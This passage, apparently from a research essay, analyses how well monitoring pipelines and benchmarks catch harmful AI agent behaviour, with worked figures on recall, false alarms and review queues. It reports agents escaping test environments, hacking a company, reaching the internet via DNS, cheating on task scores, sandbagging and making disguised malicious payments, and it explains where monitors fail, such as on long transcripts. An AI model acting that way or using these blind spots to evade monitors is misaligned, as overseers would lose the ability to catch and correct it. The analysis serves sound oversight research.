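| The monitor reads the relevant part of the run | 90% | 900 |
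| The monitor flags it | 90% | 810 |
| A filter keeps the flag | 80% | 648 |
| The summary and ranking bring it to a reviewer | 70% | 454 |
| The reviewer recognises the harm | 83% | 377 |

No stage here is terrible, yet the pipeline catches only 38% of the harm. A company that tested the monitor alone would report 90%.

Each stage's percentage must describe the runs that reach that stage. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of all harmful runs and a filter, tested separately, keeps 80% of them. If their errors are independent, they catch 72% together. If the filter drops every harmful run that the monitor would have missed, they catch 80%. If they never miss the same run, they catch 70%. When filters run in series, shared blind spots therefore lose fewer harmful runs than separate ones do, but they make a second model much less useful as an independent check on the first.

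The idealised model used earlier gives a sense of how much recall a small review team costs. Let harmful flags score 3 units higher than harmless ones on average, and let the filter pass only as many harmless flags as people can read:

| Reviews per week, for 100,000 flags | Harmless flags the filter can pass | Recall of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 39% |
| 500 | 1 in 200 | 66% |
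| 5,000 | 1 in 20 | 91% |

If the number of flags grew tenfold and the team stayed at 50 reviews, the filter's recall would fall to about 19%. Hiring can't keep pace with that growth for long, but a filter that separated the two groups by 4.6 units instead of 3 would keep 90% of harmful flags with the same 50 reviews.

A looser first stage would make things worse unless the filters improved as well. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each customer conversation just after replying. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. That may be a good setting for a first pass, but on 50 to 100 million internal transcripts a week, it would produce 500,000 to a million false flags, and the filters would have to discard all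 but one in 10,000 or 20,000.

### Queues and surges

A team that can handle 50 alarms a week shouldn't plan to receive 50. Alarms arrive irregularly, and a team that is always busy has no slack to catch up after a bad day. In the simplest model of a queue, alarms arrive at random and review times vary randomly too. The average time from alarm to finished review is then 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of alarms the team can review per week and λ the number that arrive. With μ at 50, this gives:

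| Alarms arriving per week | Average time until a review is finished |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 working days |
| 40 | Half a working day |
| 45 | One working day |
| 49 | Five working days |

At 50 or more, the queue grows without limit. Alarms from agents tend to cluster, so real waits would be longer than these. A developer who wants reviews within a day should therefore set the false alarm budget well below what reviewers could handle if they never stopped working.

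A sudden incident is harder to plan for. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags when people can review about 50 a week, and say clearing the backlog could take years. It would take about two years if no other alarms arrived. If 40 ordinary alarms a week kept coming, reviewers could clear only ten flags a week from the backlog, and finishing it would take nearly ten years.

The example is deliberately stark. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company could speed up review in an emergency, but doubt this would be enough. Five thousand flags from one incident would also probably share a few causes, so a reviewer could read some of them and then stop all the agents involved. That would contain the harm, but someone would still have to find out what the agents had done.

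OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up. METR used AI models to read most of this material, which cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. It had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, notes that the AI agents doing this analysis were often unreliable.

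A response can be slow even with no queue. In a case OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. At 150 calls an hour, an agent would make about 45 calls before the review began and another 375 before the run ended. More reviewers or fewer false alarms would have saved at most three minutes. Letting the reviewer pause the run before investigating might have saved much more.

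Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, ask whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast agents act. At the same pace, an agent makes 75 calls in that time, and Anthropic's delay of up to a week allows 25,000. A review that late will rarely stop the incident in the transcript, but it can help prevent later ones by showing that a model tends to misbehave.

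### The recall figure that neither company publishes

Both companies offer evidence that their monitors work. Anthropic tests its monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do, and reports how many the monitors flag. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that employees might have missed.

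Neither result measures the recall of the whole pipeline. A later filter can still drop a synthetic attack that the monitor flags, and Anthropic hasn't published the share that reach a person. In the example above, that share would be 45%, even though the monitor flags 90% of the attacks it reads. OpenAI's result is weak evidence of high recall if employees notice only the obvious cases, because a monitor could catch all of those and still miss most of the well-hidden ones.

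The companies are fairly open about this gap. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's risk report as saying that the company "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

Outsiders would need four numbers to judge such a pipeline: the share of each kind of traffic that the monitors read, the share of planted attacks that reach a person, the share of those that the person recognises, and the time all this takes. The planted attacks would also have to resemble real ones. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar measure, the share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and people, but warn that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. American airport security already runs similar tests by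 projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

Testing the whole pipeline would take little of the reviewers' time. If Anthropic planted 100 attacks a year at the start of a pipeline like the one in the example, about 45 would reach a reviewer, or less than one a week. If reviewers recognised 38 of them, the 95% confidence interval for overall recall would run from about 29% to 48%. That interval is wide, but it would easily distinguish a recall of 38% from one of 90%.

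Developers can reasonably keep some details of their monitoring secret. The public version of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* omits a description of the simple ways to disable monitoring, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. But a single recall figure would help a misaligned model much less than a list of weaknesses.

Independent evaluators could check the rest in private. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these evaluators examine both whether the monitors raise flags and whether those flags are properly escalated and reviewed.

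Any such figure would need regular updating. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make agents possible to monitor, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A monitor that depends on reading an agent's chain of thought could lose recall with a new model, and reviewers might not notice if its false-alarm rate stayed the same.

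### Auditing runs that no monitor flagged

Planted attacks test only for kinds of harm that somebody has thought of. To find other kinds, people have to read some runs that raised no alarm. Anthropic has argued that doing this with its customers' traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern deployments. The privacy concern is weaker for a company's own agents, which mostly work on its own code. The scale objection applies to reading every run, but an audit needs only a sample.

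A purely random sample would be nearly useless for rare harm. If reviewers spent ten of their 50 weekly reviews on random unflagged transcripts and found no harm in a year, the rule of three would put the rate of harm below 3/520, or about 0.6%. At 50 million transcripts a week, almost 300,000 could still be harmful.

The same ten reviews would be far more informative if they went to flags that the filters had discarded. There are only about 100,000 of these a week, so a year without finding harm would suggest that at most about 600 harmful runs a week are lost at this stage. In the idealised model, cutting ordinary reviews from 50 to 40 to make room for this audit lowers the filter's recall only from 39% to 36%.

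To find harm that the first monitors never flag, reviewers need a different kind of sample, with a few runs from every type of task. In September 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had searched about 481 million past transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* says that models had this unintended access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic didn't notice until OpenAI's incident prompted a large review. Those runs were a tiny part of Anthropic's traffic, so a uniform sample of a few hundred transcripts would probably have missed them. Somebody who read five runs from each evaluation, and knew that the models were supposed to be offline, would have had a good chance of finding the problem months earlier.

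## Benchmarks for agent monitors: which error rates they report and which they should

Benchmarks can supply some of the figures that AI companies don't publish about their monitors, because benchmark designers know which runs contain harm. But the designers disagree about what to count, as people in network security disagreed about whether to count packets or sessions.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tests how soon a monitor detects a coding agent's first unauthorised action, such as sending passwords to an outside server. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a monitor can find the "decisive error" that makes a team of agents fail its task. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) examines whether a monitor can distinguish an agent that cheats to raise its score from one that simply fails. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues,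 2026) studies how a monitor's suspicion changes as transcripts get longer.

| Benchmark | One test case | One false alarm | One success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felicia and colleagues | A run of 3 to 20 steps, judged at every step | A harmless run with any alarm | An alarm at the first violation or within three steps after it |
| Zhang and colleagues | A run of 11.5 turns on average, judged at every turn | A harmless run with any alarm | Naming the exact turn of the decisive error |
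| Kezendirane | A run of up to 30 actions, judged once | An honest run that scores above a fixed threshold | A run with attempted cheating that scores above it |
| Yang and colleagues | A run of up to 50,000 tokens or more, judged once | Not defined, because the main measure has no threshold | A higher average score for malicious runs than for harmless ones |

### When an alarm counts as a catch

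Most benchmarks count a harmful run as caught if the monitor raises an alarm anywhere in it. An alarm at step 2 then counts as catching a violation at step 9, although the agent had done nothing wrong by then. Felicia and colleagues give such alarms no credit for timing. In their evaluation, the monitor sees each step before it runs, one at a time, and only its first alarm counts.

Under this rule, a monitor with high recall can still score poorly. One monitor, which searches each step for 847 suspicious text patterns, raised an alarm in 86% of the rogue runs. But only 23% of those alarms came at the violation or within three steps after it, about the same as picking steps at random. It therefore caught only about 20% of rogue runs in time. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, raised an alarm in 95% of rogue runs and caught about 85% in time.

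The benchmark's headline measure is the share of detected rogue runs that the monitor caught in time, which favours monitors that raise few alarms. A judge based on OpenAI's o4-mini scores 97% on this measure, and the GPT-4.1-mini judge scores 89%. But the o4-mini judge detects fewer rogue runs, so both judges catch about 85% of all rogue runs in time.

Zhang and colleagues score monitors on which turn they identify as the error, so a monitor that raises the alarm ten turns late can still get full marks if it identifies the right turn. Their main score also covers only failed runs, so false alarms on successful runs don't lower it. GPT-4.1 scores higher than the small model Qwen2.5-7B (27 versus 21), although it raised false alarms in 86% of harmless runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 46%. They publish these false-alarm rates separately from the main score.

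### False alarms on short, tidy runs

Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B as a monitor, and it raised false alarms in 4 of 169 harmless runs (2.4%). General models given only a prompt did far worse. The best of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raised false alarms in 43% of harmless runs, and Gemma3-4B did so in 98%.

Even the good results would be poor on long runs. If first alarms come at a steady rate per step, the published figures imply the following:

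| Monitor | Average length of a run | Per-trajectory false-alarm rate | Implied per-step rate | Implied rate over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B monitor | 11.5 | 2.4% | 0.2% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge in the test by Felicia and colleagues | 12.7 | 5.6% | 0.45% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5 | 43% | 4.8% | Practically 100% |

The GPT-4.1-mini judge's implied per-step false-alarm rate is close to the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's classifier. Zhang and colleagues describe a monitor as deployable if it raises false alarms in at most 20% of harmless runs and locates at least half of the decisive errors. That false-alarm limit might be acceptable for runs of a dozen turns, but at the same per-turn rate, about 86% of harmless 100-turn runs would raise a false alarm.

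The harmless runs in this test are also unusually free of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues discarded successful runs that contained a tool error, or in which a judge model flagged any turn as straying from the goal. This was reasonable, since a run can succeed despite a real mistake, but agents in ordinary use often hit errors and recover, and such episodes can set off a monitor. In three of the trained monitor's four false alarms, the agents were working on a maths problem and one of them briefly reported that a correct answer was wrong. In the paper's printed example, the agent corrected itself one turn later. A monitor that waited a turn before raising the alarm might have avoided this false alarm, but it would also have flagged real errors a turn later.

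The trained monitor still did well, identifying the exact turn of the decisive error in 60% of failed runs. Dubey's CUSUM monitor did far worse on the same collection, but it learned only from healthy runs, while the trained monitor learned from about a thousand labelled failures.

A different set of harmless runs can reverse the ranking of two monitors. Felicia and colleagues took their main results from 108 rogue and 108 clean runs based on incidents that they had not used in developing the monitors. They ran other experiments on a larger set of 639 rogue and 639 clean runs:

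| Monitor | False-alarm rate on 108 clean runs | False-alarm rate on 639 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 77.8% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 5.6% | 36.4% |

The paper explains that the larger set shares its templates with the runs used to develop the text patterns, which made its clean runs too easy for the patterns and too hard for the judge. It also says that the methods rank the same way on both sets, which is true for timing but not for false alarms. The judge's false alarm rate is much lower than the patterns' on the smaller set and much higher on the larger one.

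### Honest failure and cheating

Honest failures are a harder test than successes for a cheating detector, because cheating and failing can both leave an agent with a higher score than it earned. In Kezendirane's task, an agent matches orders to delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The agent can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. Kezendirane replayed every run to check whether the agent had tried either.

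Several monitors then judged the same 60 runs:

| Monitor | Cheating attempts caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, first prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B, second prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, first prompt | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.80 |
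| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.98 |

Rewriting the prompt mostly traded the small model's missed cheating for false alarms. Gemini was better at telling cheating from honest failures, but the samples are small. It raised one false alarm in 35 honest failures, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 15%, and caught 9 of 14 cases of cheating, which is consistent with a recall anywhere from 39% to 84%.

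In a larger experiment, the small model with the first prompt flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. The high rate on successes suggests that the model wasn't mainly confusing failure with cheating. A single false-alarm rate covering both groups would have hidden this.

The two fixed rules did best because they describe the two tricks exactly. They caught none of the runs that used a third trick, in which the agent adds extra orders to its list and completes them to raise its percentage. Gemini also flagged none of 25 such runs, although it usually described the extra work correctly. The small model, given the full log, flagged all 25, but its explanation was always that the agent had removed required orders, which was false. A reviewer who checked that explanation against the log might well dismiss a correct alarm.

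Hall and Thompson tested stronger models as auditors on transcripts that people had labelled for METR. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a benchmark's score) and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case.

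A simple calculation supports the distinction. If a share π of runs is harmful, a monitor with recall R and false-alarm rate f flags a share F = πR + (1 − π)f of all runs, so

π = (F − f) / (R − f).

Suppose an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 6.5% of runs. These rates imply that 2% of all runs are harmful and that three-quarters of the flagged runs are harmless. But if the false-alarm rate is actually 6%, only 0.7% of all runs are harmful. Estimating the frequency of a rare harm therefore requires measuring the false-alarm rate very precisely.

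### One verdict on the whole transcript

A monitor that reads the finished transcript and gives one verdict can still raise more false alarms on longer transcripts, because they contain more harmless steps that might look suspicious. If the monitor scores a transcript by its most suspicious step, it raises a false alarm on exactly the same runs as a monitor that checks every step against the same threshold. Its threshold therefore also has to rise with length to keep the false alarm rate per run from growing.

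In the idealised model used earlier, the contrast between harmful and harmless runs fades as runs get longer. Harmless steps score 0 on average, and a harmful run contains one extra step that scores 3 on average. With 10 harmless steps, the highest score in a harmful run is about 1.5 points above that in a harmless run. The gap falls to 0.7 points with 100 harmless steps and 0.3 with 1,000. A good judge would use context to recognise that some suspicious-looking steps are harmless, so the gap could shrink more slowly in practice.

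Yang and colleagues measured this gap directly. Their agent reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends, then pays them. In malicious runs, it might pay an address with one letter changed or split a forbidden payment into three smaller ones. The researchers lengthened the runs by adding email and file searches, and placed the malicious steps at the beginning, middle or end. Each combination of length and position had 20 runs, each paired with a harmless version. Seven Claude models read whole transcripts and rated their suspicion from 1 to 5.

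Beyond 30,000 tokens, the standard monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than malicious ones. By 50,000 tokens, the average gap between the two ratings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close to zero. Each group had so few runs that a small negative gap could be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that the monitors could no longer distinguish malicious runs from harmless ones.

Length may not be the only cause. For two of the four kinds of violation, added filler made up 10% or less of transcripts between 20,000 and 30,000 tokens but about 47% of those between 30,000 and 40,000. The monitors may have been reacting to the filler's pointless searches, which would make any agent look odd. The split payments are a cleaner test of length because filler was never more than about 10% of those transcripts, and the gap collapsed there too. But some monitors often refused to judge these runs.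 Claude Haiku 4.5 refused at least 80% of them at every length, apparently because it treated the question as a request to help with money laundering.

The proposed remedy is a ledger of relevant facts, such as each payment and its recipient, which one model extracts from the whole transcript without judging them. A second model reads only the ledger and rates how suspicious it is. On transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens, this restored the gap to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, and the neutral wording avoided the refusals.

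This is a large improvement, but it required a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, so the developer must know in advance what to look for. The second model can't recover a fact that the first leaves out. A developer who used all four versions would have four chances of a false alarm on each run. The results are average scores, so they don't show how many harmless runs would cross a given threshold.

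*TRACE*, a June 2026 paper by Mittapalli and colleagues, addresses the same difficulty by combining evidence across steps. According to Kezendirane, this helps when the evidence is spread over distant actions, as in split payments. As with CUSUM, developers would have to calibrate the threshold on long runs.

Other tests confirm that judges become less accurate as runs get longer, though some more than others. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compares models that judge each step of a run. On the longest quarter of runs, their accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22. A common mistake was to mark correct steps as wrong based on rules the task didn't contain, which directly causes false alarms.

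*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short transcripts did barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short transcripts did not predict this drop. The average over all seven declined smoothly, a pattern that matched no individual monitor.

Monitors also miss more as transcripts grow longer. Kezendirane cites a study by Martin and Roger in which leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. A monitor that misses 3% of such actions in a short transcript would then miss 6% to 90% of them.

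Judging a run only at its end also delays the verdict. At 150 calls an hour, a run of 1,000 steps takes almost seven hours, so if harm begins at a random point, the verdict comes over three hours later on average. Judging the transcript every hundred steps would shorten the delay but bring back repeated checks. Splitting a transcript that is too long for the judge to read at once would also bring back repeated checks.

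### Equal AUC, different monitors

Many benchmarks summarise a monitor by its AUC, which averages recall over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. The range below 0.1%, which matters most for long runs and large volumes, gets a thousandth of the weight in that average.

Suppose two monitors both have an AUC of 0.95, and both give harmless runs scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Monitor A gives nearly all harmful runs moderately high scores, with a mean of 1.84 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Monitor B gives some harmful runs very high scores and others ordinary ones, with a mean of 3.68 and a standard deviation of 2. If all the scores are normally distributed, the monitors compare as follows:

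| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recall at a 10% per-trajectory false-alarm rate | 87% | 88% |
| Recall at 1% | 16% | 75% |
| Recall at 0.1% | 0.6% | 62% |
| Precision at 0.1%, if half of all runs are harmful | 86% | 99.8% |
| Precision at 0.1%, if 8.1% are harmful | 35% | 98% |
| Precision at 0.1%, if one run in 1,000 is harmful | 0.6% | 38% |

A developer could choose either monitor at a 10% false-alarm rate, but at 0.1%, B catches about a hundred times as many harmful runs as A. Kezendirane's results include a real but less extreme example. Gemini had a higher AUC with the first prompt but caught more cheating with the second at the same false-alarm rate, one in 35 honest failures.

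The last three rows show how a high share of harmful runs in a benchmark inflates precision. When half the runs are harmful, even Monitor A looks trustworthy, although it misses more than 99% of the harmful runs. About half the runs are harmful in both the collection by Zhang and colleagues and the main test by Felicia and colleagues. Felicia and colleagues calculate precision for an 8.1% share instead, which is the proportion in their full test set of 7,935 runs. At that share, 60% of the GPT-4.1-mini judge's alarms would be real.

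They call 8.1% conservative because other studies report failure rates of 24% to 82%. But benchmarks designed to provoke harm are a poor guide to failure rates in ordinary use. Zhang found each kind of severe misbehaviour in 2% of real coding sessions. At that rate the judge's precision would be 26%, and at one run in 1,000 it would be 1.7%.

Base rates vary between settings, even for one kind of failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that agents falsely claimed success in 3% of their failed telecom tasks but in 45% to 48% of their failures in other customer-service settings. Benchmarks should therefore publish recall and false-alarm rates, so developers can calculate precision for their own base rate.

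### A minimum report

Published results for the GPT-4.1-mini judge in the test by Felicia and colleagues are more complete than most. Even so, they leave some important gaps:

| What a benchmark should report | The GPT-4.1-mini judge |
|---|---|
| Per-step false-alarm rate, with an interval | Not published; about 0.45% if steady |
| Per-trajectory false-alarm rate, with an interval | 5.6%, with a 95% interval of about 2.6% to 11.6% |
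| Results by length of run | Published for timing, not for false alarms |
| Recall at per-trajectory rates of 1% and 0.1% | Not published |
| Detection delay | Median of 0 steps, excluding the 7% of alarms that came too early |
| False alarms per 1,000 agent-hours | Not published; about 680 at 150 calls an hour |
| Assumed base rate, with the resulting precision | 8.1%, giving 60% |
| Review load | Not published; about 110 hours of review per 1,000 agent-hours at ten minutes per alarm |

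Benchmarks should report false-alarm rates both per step and per run, because the right one to use depends on what an alarm triggers, and developers can't reliably calculate one from the other when alarms cluster. Benchmarks that stop at the first alarm can't measure the per-step rate directly. They could instead let the monitor continue to the end of each harmless run and count every alarm.

Benchmarks that report timing by run length should also report false alarms by run length. Of the violations the judge detected, it caught 71% in time in runs of 3 to 8 steps, but 47% in runs of 15 to 20. Longer runs have more harmless steps before the violation, so the judge has more chances to raise a premature alarm. If it raised false alarms at a constant rate per step, matching its 36.4% false-alarm rate on those runs, it would raise a premature alarm in about 8% of the short rogue runs and 25%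 of the long ones. That could explain most of the decline, but without false-alarm rates by length, readers can't separate premature alarms from slow detection.

Monitors are comparable when they have the same false-alarm rate or send the same number of runs for review. When *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compared detectors at the same number of reviews, classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best language-model judge. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate still depends on which harmful runs are in the test. Control evaluations cover a harder case, in which the agent tries to evade its monitor.

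A company can use alarms per 1,000 agent-hours and the review time per alarm to convert error rates into a review workload and compare it with the number of reviewers it has. In the example, every nine hours of agent work would need about one hour of human review. A benchmark should state the agent pace and review time it assumes, so that a developer whose agents work faster can scale the result.

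### Cost, scarce data and different deployments

Testing on many more benign runs costs little when the runs are short. The full test set by Felicia and colleagues contains 6,657 independently generated benign runs, which they use to set the base rate but not to measure the judge's main false-alarm rate. At their price of 30 cents per 1,000 steps, running the judge on all of them would cost about $25. If it raised no alarms, the rule of three would support a per-trajectory false-alarm rate of at most 0.05%.

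Long runs cost more to test, especially if the monitor rereads the entire history at every step. As calculated earlier, supporting a 1% limit takes at least 299 harmless runs. If each run has 1,000 steps, this would cost about $90 with the GPT-4.1-mini judge, which reads only the current step and the five before it. Rereading the entire history at every step would raise the cost to roughly $7,500, or roughly $75,000 for a 0.1% limit. An academic group might reasonably stop at 1% and say so, but $75,000 is a small sum for a company with thousands of agents.

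The shorter history may not hurt performance. On runs of up to 20 steps, the judge caught 59% of detected violations in time when it read five earlier steps and 55% when it read all the earlier steps.

When harm is rare, almost all runs in ordinary logs are harmless, so reviewers can estimate a monitor's false-alarm rate by checking only the runs it flags. If it flags 1% of 3,000 runs, they have 30 to review. Some unflagged runs will be harmful, but if these make up 2% of all runs, they barely change the estimate.

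A more serious objection is that long harmless runs are scarce. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, only about 43 of 4,265 sessions had more than 1,438 tool calls. Even zero false alarms in 43 harmless runs would support only an upper limit of about 7% on the false alarm rate. A benchmark should report that limit, loose as it is, rather than average the long runs with the far more numerous short ones.

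Benchmarks can still use runs that end early by applying the method medical researchers use to estimate survival when patients leave a study. Suppose 1,000 harmless runs all last at least 100 steps, and five have an alarm by then. Of the rest, 200 continue to step 1,000, and four of those have their first alarm before then. The chance of reaching step 1,000 without an alarm is 99.5% × 98%, or 97.5%, so the false-alarm rate for a 1,000-step run is about 2.5%. Dividing the nine runs with alarms by 1,000 would give only 0.9%. The estimate assumes that the runs that ended early would have had alarms at the same rate if they had continued, which may be wrong if long tasks involve different work. Joining short runs together would be a worse substitute, because the filler that Yang and colleagues added may itself have made harmless runs look suspicious.

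A benchmark's false-alarm rate may not hold in another company's deployment. The GPT-4.1-mini judge, for example, had a false-alarm rate of 5.6% on one set of coding runs and 36.4% on another. Developers can measure false alarms on their own logs without any examples of harm, but they usually have too few harmful runs to measure recall. If the benchmark publishes recall at many thresholds, a developer can choose the threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate on their own logs and look up the benchmark's recall at that threshold.

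That recall may not carry over either, because real harmful runs may differ from the benchmark's. The ratio of harmless to hacked runs can also affect detection, as it did substantially in a different paper called *TRACE*, by Deshpande and colleagues, which Kezendirane cites. A developer can check the published recall by planting a few dozen harmful runs in the company's own traffic. If the benchmark gives a recall of 80% and the monitor catches only 15 of 30 planted runs, that figure is almost certainly too high for that deployment.
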